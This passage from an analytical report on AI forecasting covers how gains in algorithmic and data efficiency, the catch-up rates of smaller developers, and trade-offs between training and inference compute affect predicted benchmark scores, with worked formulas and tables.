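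The share that depends on scale could also be higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Data on released models can't yet settle this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test for scale dependence.

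If most gains grow with scale, part of what forecasters have measured as yearly progress comes from larger training runs. If those runs stopped growing, efficiency would improve more slowly too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another reading, that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. The past rate of improvement at small scale might then understate what researchers could achieve if they tried.

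### Better data

Better data could also explain large gains without any great change in algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that developers have moved from raw web text to carefully processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues could not detect this effect in their experiments because they trained and tested every model on the same collection of web text.

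Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer training data and newer model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

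When they changed both at once, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. This is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, 12 and 3.7, which is about 44. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed the same pattern.

These results show that data mattered more than algorithms for small models on easy questions. The balance may be different for large models, as Patel and Han acknowledge. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs but a large one can spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful once compute was high enough. Much of the research on model design has also served to keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't measurably reduce the compute needed in a small experiment.

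Contests to train small models as quickly as possible provide another kind of evidence. A popular target is the performance of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If so, progress on small models has been much faster than Patel and Han's experiments suggest. But Cunningham and colleagues give no source for the figure, and programmers can shorten training time by using the chips better, without reducing compute.

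Ho concludes that better data and scale both matter. Models improved considerably in 2025 although training compute grew little, which favours data as the explanation for recent progress. Gains that appear only in larger runs can't easily explain that improvement. Gains from data can continue when compute stops growing, but they also have limits. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only improve a fixed stock of text so far. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or newly written material, which might extend that stock.

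### A forecast for two years ahead

If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives, it grows 25-fold in two years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 25 × 9, or 225-fold, in that time. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, effective compute grows 2,500-fold, and across his interval the growth ranges from 100-fold to 62,500-fold.

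The table converts these figures into scores for a benchmark on which today's best model gets 5 per cent. It assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, as Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute after two years | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25× | 14% |
| 2× | 100× | 20% |
| 3× | 225× | 25% |
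| 10× | 2,500× | 44% |
| 50× | 62,500× | 70% |

A forecaster who ignores efficiency would predict 14 per cent, which is below Ho's entire range. Correcting for efficiency removes that bias but still leaves a range of 20 to 70 per cent. Knowing more about developers' spending would not narrow it much. If training compute grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold, it would grow 16-fold or 36-fold over two years instead of 25-fold, a small difference given that Ho's interval for efficiency covers a factor of 625.

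In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a model of whether AI research could speed itself up. The rate of efficiency progress, here mainly the efficiency of running models, accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The other five inputs together account for 24 per cent.

The forecast also depends on why efficiency improves. The next table compares two extreme cases that fit the same history, in which compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold each year. In one, efficiency improves threefold every year regardless of how much compute grows. In the other, the whole gain comes from larger training runs.

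| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute after two years, if efficiency improves regardless | Effective compute after two years, if the gain comes only from larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 225× | 225× |
| 2× | 36× | 10× |
| None | 9× | 1× |

As long as compute keeps growing at the old rate, the two cases give the same forecast, and a forecaster can't tell from past data which one holds. The forecasts diverge when growth slows, for example because developers run short of money or electricity. New models would then repeatedly fall short of a forecast that assumed a steady yearly gain.

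The same distinction matters for developers with small budgets. If efficiency improves regardless of scale, a run of 10^23 FLOP benefits as much from new methods as a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the gains come mostly from scale, the smaller run benefits much less, and a forecast that applies the frontier's rate of efficiency improvement to small runs will be too high.

Researchers could measure the difference by training old and new methods on old and new data at several scales, some much closer to the frontier than 10^19 FLOP. For released models, the main obstacle is missing information. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models since 2024. If a new model scores 44 per cent when the forecast was 25 per cent, outsiders often can't tell whether its developer found better methods or used more compute than estimated.

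## Estimating how soon smaller training runs reach the same capability

Forecasters often confuse the date a capability first appears with the date a developer can match it using a tenth or a hundredth of the training compute. The first date depends on the largest training runs and the best methods available for them. The time between the two dates depends on the catch-up rate, the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a fixed capability falls each year. If a capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP and the catch-up rate is tenfold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP should reach it one year later and one of 10^24 FLOP two years later.

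The catch-up rate is easier to measure than efficiency at the frontier, because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates for existing models. Measuring efficiency at the frontier requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than it was ever given. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early measurement of catch-up in image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 per cent in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Recent estimates of the rate for language models are much higher.

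### Why followers can move faster

One reason is distillation, which mainly helps followers because a stronger model must first exist to supply the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example: DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

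Distillation doesn't need much data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into smaller models. Distillation reduced pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and much more for a narrow one.

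Strong models can also write other kinds of synthetic training data, and followers can copy published methods or hire people who know the unpublished ones. Even just knowing that something is possible helps competitors decide where to direct their effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced reasoning models of their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, although Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

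### An estimate of 16× to 60× a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to measure the rate directly. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each of several scores, spaced five points apart, the author fitted a line to the lowest compute used to reach that score over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

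Each line depends on very few models, three to eight for the scores that count towards the average. The rates range from about ninefold a year at a score of 20 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45. Without the line for 45, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, a difference too large to be explained by a week of improvement in training methods.

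In a reply, one critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely considered inefficient. The author repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold. The critic conceded the point but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so widely, and suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient models.

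The author and the critic nevertheless made similar forecasts. The author predicted a 20-fold reduction, and the critic a 13-fold one, in the compute needed by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Both thought threefold a year was too low. After considering other evidence, the author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

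Among more recent models, the estimated rate depends heavily on the starting point. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 148 on the Epoch AI index of capabilities, close to Grok 4 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. It used 86 times less compute than Grok 4 and came out less than seven months later, which would mean that the compute needed falls about 3,100-fold a year. It used 11 times less than GPT-5 and came out less than six months later, which would mean a fall of about 170-fold a year. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and both comparisons mix progress over time with differences between companies.

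Comparing two models from the same company avoids the second problem. The MIRI analysis does this for Alibaba's Qwen models. A small Qwen3 reasoning model beat the much larger Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later, with one-eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 47-fold a year. But the small model wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index, and by the author's estimate it cost about 11 times as much to run. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore came from additional inference compute.

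### What falling prices can show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give a much lower figure, about threefold a year, in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running various models on a benchmark from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the number of tokens by the price per token. Among the models with the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

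To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the improvement in hardware. This left a yearly gain of 3.2-fold on GPQA (90 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold on AIME, a mathematics competition (1.4 to 7.9). When they included open-weight models that were poor value for money, the gain on GPQA disappeared.

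This figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training one, so it does not directly contradict the higher estimates. Suppose a new model has a third of an old model's parameters and matches its capability. Each token then takes about a third of the compute. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, training compute also falls threefold if the amount of training text stays the same, ninefold if the text shrinks to a third, and not at all if the text triples. Running costs can also fall because a model reasons more concisely or runs on better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the threefold figure mainly to distillation.

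Other estimates of running costs include improvements in hardware. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

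Ruiloba Portilla, who worked on a MIRI fellowship, estimated that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average of the same data gave 32,000-fold, because o1, which set the starting price for one score, was exceptionally expensive. Without that score, the weighted average was 27-fold.

No single rate fits all capabilities. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. But the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A capability can therefore be very expensive when it first appears and cheap soon afterwards.

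### The time for a tenfold fall

If the catch-up rate is r per year, the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in 12 / log₁₀ r months.

| Catch-up rate per year | Tenfold less training compute | Hundredfold less training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

The dollar cost of training to a given capability falls somewhat faster than the compute required. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year. At a catch-up rate of threefold a year, the cost would therefore fall tenfold in about 18 months, compared with 25 months for the compute.

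A constant rate is less plausible over longer periods, because some capabilities may require a minimum model size. Ruiloba Portilla cites research which found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. If the training text shrinks in proportion to the model, training that smaller model takes 1/10,000 as much compute. Developers would achieve that reduction in 27 months if the compute needed kept falling 60-fold a year, so either the rate slows before then or Epoch AI is wrong about the limits of small models.

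### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

A distilled model may match its teacher on a benchmark and be much worse at other things. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 93 per cent on MATH, against 97 for R1. On AIME it scored 56 per cent against 80, and on GPQA 49 against 72. A forecaster who looked only at MATH would conclude that the small model had almost caught up.

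Less familiar tests suggest that the standard benchmarks understate the delay. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch AI capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a new test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The UK's AISI found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On longer tasks, it was level with one from seven months earlier.

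These differences are only a few months, but they change the catch-up rate a lot. If a follower with a tenth of the compute needs four months to match a capability, the rate is 1,000-fold a year, but if it needs seven months, the rate is about 50-fold a year.

### Will the gap between large and small developers close?

Diminishing returns could let small developers catch up even if large ones keep spending more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer with one that spends a constant $1,000 on each training run. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit from a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware and a 2.8-fold yearly improvement in training efficiency. The frontier developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Their losses follow

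L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

where C is effective compute. With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the frontier developer is spending over 300,000 times as much, but its loss is already so close to the floor of 1.7 that it has little left to gain.

The argument holds only if small differences in loss are unimportant. In the paper's calculations, the frontier developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row. The paper also acknowledges that a small advantage can decide a contest between competing systems, and that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may teach skills beyond predicting human text. If they do, the two developers would no longer be approaching the same floor.

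The model also assumes that better methods help both developers equally. Gundlach's later experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that most gains grow with compute, in which case better methods help the frontier developer more.

*Meek Models* reports mixed evidence from real models. The best models in a fixed price range came closer to the best models overall. But when the comparison used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow.

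Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Large developers can also copy small ones, and can afford to run more experiments. Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. Frontier developers can also make their strongest models harder to distil by withholding them.

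Evidence from 2026 so far shows followers staying close to the frontier but not clearly catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 6–7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

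A short delay also doesn't prove that the follower used less compute. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as the next largest open-weight model. Moonshot may have caught up partly by training a much larger model. To estimate the catch-up rate from such a release, a forecaster needs to know the model's training compute as well as the delay.

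The delay may also depend on when new methods appear. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer moves ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning models, and others close the gap once they work out how to copy it. A forecaster who measures the gap just before the next breakthrough will therefore underestimate how long followers take to catch up.

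## Adding the compute spent when a model is used

A forecaster can estimate training compute and efficiency correctly and still predict the wrong score, because the score also depends on how much compute the model uses on each task. To correct for this, the forecaster needs to know how much extra inference compute would keep performance the same after a given reduction in training compute. That amount depends on the task and on how the user uses the inference compute.

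### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to spend more compute when a model is used is to let it write more before it answers. For a model with N parameters, each additional token takes about 2 × N FLOP, a third of what a token takes in training. This rises somewhat once the text is very long. Every new token can build on the earlier ones, so the model can split a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. Developers train reasoning models to make good use of long outputs.

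A user can also have the model attempt a task many times and then select one answer, either by vote or with a checker, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. In *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI's Noam Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Taking its most common answer, instead of the answer from a single attempt, raised its score on MATH from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent. Brown says the gains from voting stop before 100 attempts. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so adding more doesn't make the user wait longer, but they use compute less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning.

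Search combines the two by extending several partial solutions, evaluating them, and dropping the poor ones. Game-playing programs did this long before language models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recounts that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer and still played the more complex game of Go at a superhuman level. It could do so because its neural networks had been trained to propose promising moves and judge the resulting positions, which made each step of the search more useful.

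Agents use inference compute in all these ways and also act between steps, for example by running a program and reading the error message. According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 worked for minutes, and current agent systems work for days or weeks.

### The chance of at least one success

The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

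1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it needs roughly 0.7 / p attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. That is about 70 attempts if p is 1 per cent, but 700,000 if p is one in a million, and no number of attempts is enough if p is zero. Repeated attempts therefore help most when the model can already solve the task occasionally. If more training raises a small p tenfold, the number of attempts needed falls by about nine-tenths.

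A forecaster can't use a benchmark's average score as p, because some problems are much harder than others. If a model solves half the problems 54 per cent of the time and the other half never, its average is 27 per cent, but ten attempts can't raise its score above 50 per cent. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports a similar result for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

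### Why the checker matters

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, which researchers call coverage or pass@k. The user still has to identify the correct attempt. In Iyengar's data, coverage on MATH rises to 98 per cent with enough attempts, while the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43 per cent. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same problem. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60 to 69 per cent, but the accuracy of the selected answer stayed at about 38 per cent.

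Suppose the system submits one of the attempts that the checker accepts, chosen at random. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the checker accepts it at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer after k attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

As k grows, this approaches a / s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. For example, a checker might accept 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 100 correct answers, of which the checker accepts 90, and 900 wrong ones, of which it accepts 45. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct, so the success rate can't exceed 67 per cent. With the same checker, the limit for a model that is right 1 per cent of the time is 15 per cent.

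A stronger model that is right 20 per cent of the time would therefore do better with one attempt than the weakest model with any number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) draws this conclusion for programming tasks with imperfect tests. It also finds that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers that pass the tests do harm.

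A forecaster can't assume that a checker measured on one model will work equally well on the next. In Iyengar's analysis, 31 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's standard tests, compared with 1.5 per cent of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B.

Ignoring the checker's errors can also make extrapolation less accurate. Iyengar used 32 attempts per problem to predict success with up to 8,192 attempts and a simulated checker. A power law, which keeps rising, missed by 7.6 percentage points on average, while a formula that accounted for the checker's errors missed by 1.9. But when the system submitted whichever software fix the checker scored highest, the power law was more accurate, missing by 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for the formula that accounted for the checker's errors.

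### Where the exchange rate comes from

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports an early measurement of the trade-off between training compute and compute during use. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Before each move, the program searched possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

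Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at inference than in training, and suggests a reason the amounts turned out so similar. A search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might occur. The experiment was tiny by current standards, using at most about 10^17 FLOP per training run, and Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

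Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the idea to language models in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They compared several techniques, including search in Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems, and estimated how the rate of exchange between training and inference compute depends on the task.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
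|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10× | 10–100× |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many permitted attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

By the less favourable estimate for reasoning tasks, training with a hundredth of the compute requires 1,000 times as much inference compute. A single technique usually reduces training compute by only about a factor of ten. Combining techniques can reduce it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the total reduction is often smaller than the separate savings suggest, because many techniques exploit the same opportunity.

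Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in their estimate for tasks whose answers are easy to check. It extrapolates programming results to twice the range of the data, and on easier mathematics problems, more attempts eventually stopped helping. The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute can also change as performance improves. In Hex, weak players needed about 40 times as much inference compute to make up for a 10-fold cut in training compute. Near perfect play, 13 times as much inference compute made up for a 40-fold cut, and at perfect play no trade was possible.

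Their analysis predates reasoning models, and they had too little data on chains of reasoning to estimate a rate for them.

### What released models show

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis of reasoning models uses published results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning about long documents. It groups the results by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

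In these averages, as in the first section, extra tokens bring diminishing returns and models with more training compute score higher. Scores levelled off in every half-year of releases. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores usually levelled off at a higher token count, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend across releases.

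These averages mix models from many companies and dates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took nine times as much training compute, and it scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, so extra inference compute may be least able to replace training compute on the tasks that matter most to safety forecasts.

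Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Grouping the published results by training compute, token count and date leaves few in each group, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The comparison of how fast the two gpt-oss models improve uses only two settings per model. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts.

### A worked example

The first section compared models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP at an equal score of 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference in tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

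A ratio of tokens is not yet a ratio of compute, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token. Suppose both models have the size that is best for their training compute by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At 2 × N FLOP per token, the compute to run the benchmark once is:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens per run | Inference compute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1,600,000 | 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP |
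| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 111,300 | 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP |

The smaller model uses about 4.5 times as much inference compute, an extra 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per run of the benchmark. Its developer saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training, and the extra inference compute would offset that saving after about 40 million runs.

The result depends on the assumed model sizes. If the two models had the same number of parameters and the stronger one had simply trained on more text, the ratio of inference compute would be the full 14. The comparison also doesn't control for release date. If the models in the smaller group are newer, better methods account for part of their performance, and the exchange rate looks too favourable.

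### Putting inference into the forecast

The forecasting formula from the first section can include inference compute as a further term:

S = f(log₁₀ C + g × t + h × log₁₀(I / I₀))

I is the inference compute per task, I₀ is the amount used in the results the forecaster fitted the curve to, and h is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference replaces. Ord, citing Villalobos and Atkinson, estimates that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, which makes h about 0.5 to 1. With a hundredfold larger inference budget, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP should then score like one trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and run on the old budget. The GPQA example implies an h of 1.5, so the uncertainty is larger than the range of 0.5 to 1 suggests.

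The extra term applies only up to the plateau, which Ord expects after a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that point h is close to zero, so a forecaster who keeps adding the same gain will overestimate scores. The forecaster can find this error without another training run.

### A few important tasks or mass use

Whether extra inference is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service with 300 million users who each send one query a day, at 1,000 tokens per query. Running a model the size of GPT-3 for a year on this service takes about ten times as much compute as training it by the Chinchilla rule.

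If such a service chose the smaller model from the worked example, and that model needed 14 times as many tokens per answer as the larger one, the extra inference would use up the whole saving in training compute in about 15 days. A laboratory that used the smaller model to answer a thousand difficult research questions would keep nearly all of the saving. It therefore takes less total compute to improve performance on a few important tasks through inference, and to improve a product for mass use through training.

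Ord adds that users can direct inference to where it helps. They can use 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger model makes every answer more expensive. But if a capability needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can perform only a hundredth as many tasks. Forecasters should therefore distinguish between a capability that someone can obtain at high cost and one that is widely used. Ord gives the example of a person seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon, who needs high performance on only a few tasks, so the cost of serving millions of users does not limit that risk. The cost of using a capability also falls quickly after it first appears.

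### Smaller models trained on more data

The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of running the model, so it does not suit developers who expect heavy use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss that a developer wants to reach and minimize the total compute instead:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

T is the number of tokens the model will process for users during its lifetime. A smaller N reduces the compute per token in both terms, but the developer has to increase D to reach the same loss. The larger T is, the more worthwhile it is to train a smaller model on more data.

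Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Sardana and colleagues calculate that the developer should instead train a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text. This raises training compute by 29 per cent but reduces total compute by 28 per cent. People in the field call this overtraining, although the additional text does not make the model worse.

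The practice has spread. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla in 2022, 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B in early 2024, and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B later that year. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those used for each token) in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Patel and Han write that frontier models now exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to a hundredfold, to save compute in both deployment and reinforcement learning. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter.

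Under the Chinchilla formula with the revised constants, training with 10^25 FLOP at 400 tokens per parameter gives a model with 65 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.93, compared with 1.91 at the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained by that rule would reach 1.93 with about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would have 190 billion parameters. The overtrained model takes 2.3 times as much compute to train as this larger model, but about a third as much per token to run. The compute saved in running it equals the extra training compute after about 22 trillion tokens, which the imagined service would process in 75 days.

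A forecaster who knows only the training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter would therefore overestimate this model's useful compute by a factor of 2.3. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about training efficiency, and anyone who knows N and D can correct it, but companies rarely publish these figures for closed models. If the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising, gains in capability per training FLOP will understate how fast methods are improving, because developers are using part of the improvement to make models cheaper to run.

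The factor of 2.3 may be too low. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that loss kept falling even at 10,000 training tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. But curves fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much extra training text helps.

### Planning training and inference together

Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each query once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

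L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L measures failure on a task after k attempts, rather than the ordinary loss, and G and γ describe how quickly further attempts reduce it. The developer has one compute budget for training, 6 × N × D, and another for inference, 2 × N × k. A model half the size can therefore make twice as many attempts with the same inference budget.

In one comparison, every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token of output. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters. It could make about two attempts within the inference budget and succeeded 27 per cent of the time. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts and succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Small overtrained models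 did better on all eight tasks, although on some of them neither model succeeded more than about 1 per cent of the time.

In these results, a task counts as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect checker. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendation for runs of up to 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation. Additional training on the tasks made the advantage of overtraining somewhat smaller. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a developer who plans for many attempts will choose a model that looks weak for its training compute when it gets only one attempt. A forecast based on single attempts would then underestimate what the system can do with many.

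### When extra inference does not help

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) expects inference-time compute to help most when a model has medium skill on a task, because weak models mostly repeat their failures and strong ones have little left to gain. Even many varied attempts can leave some tasks unsolved. Iyengar examined 175 agent systems on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found 26 problems that no system had solved.

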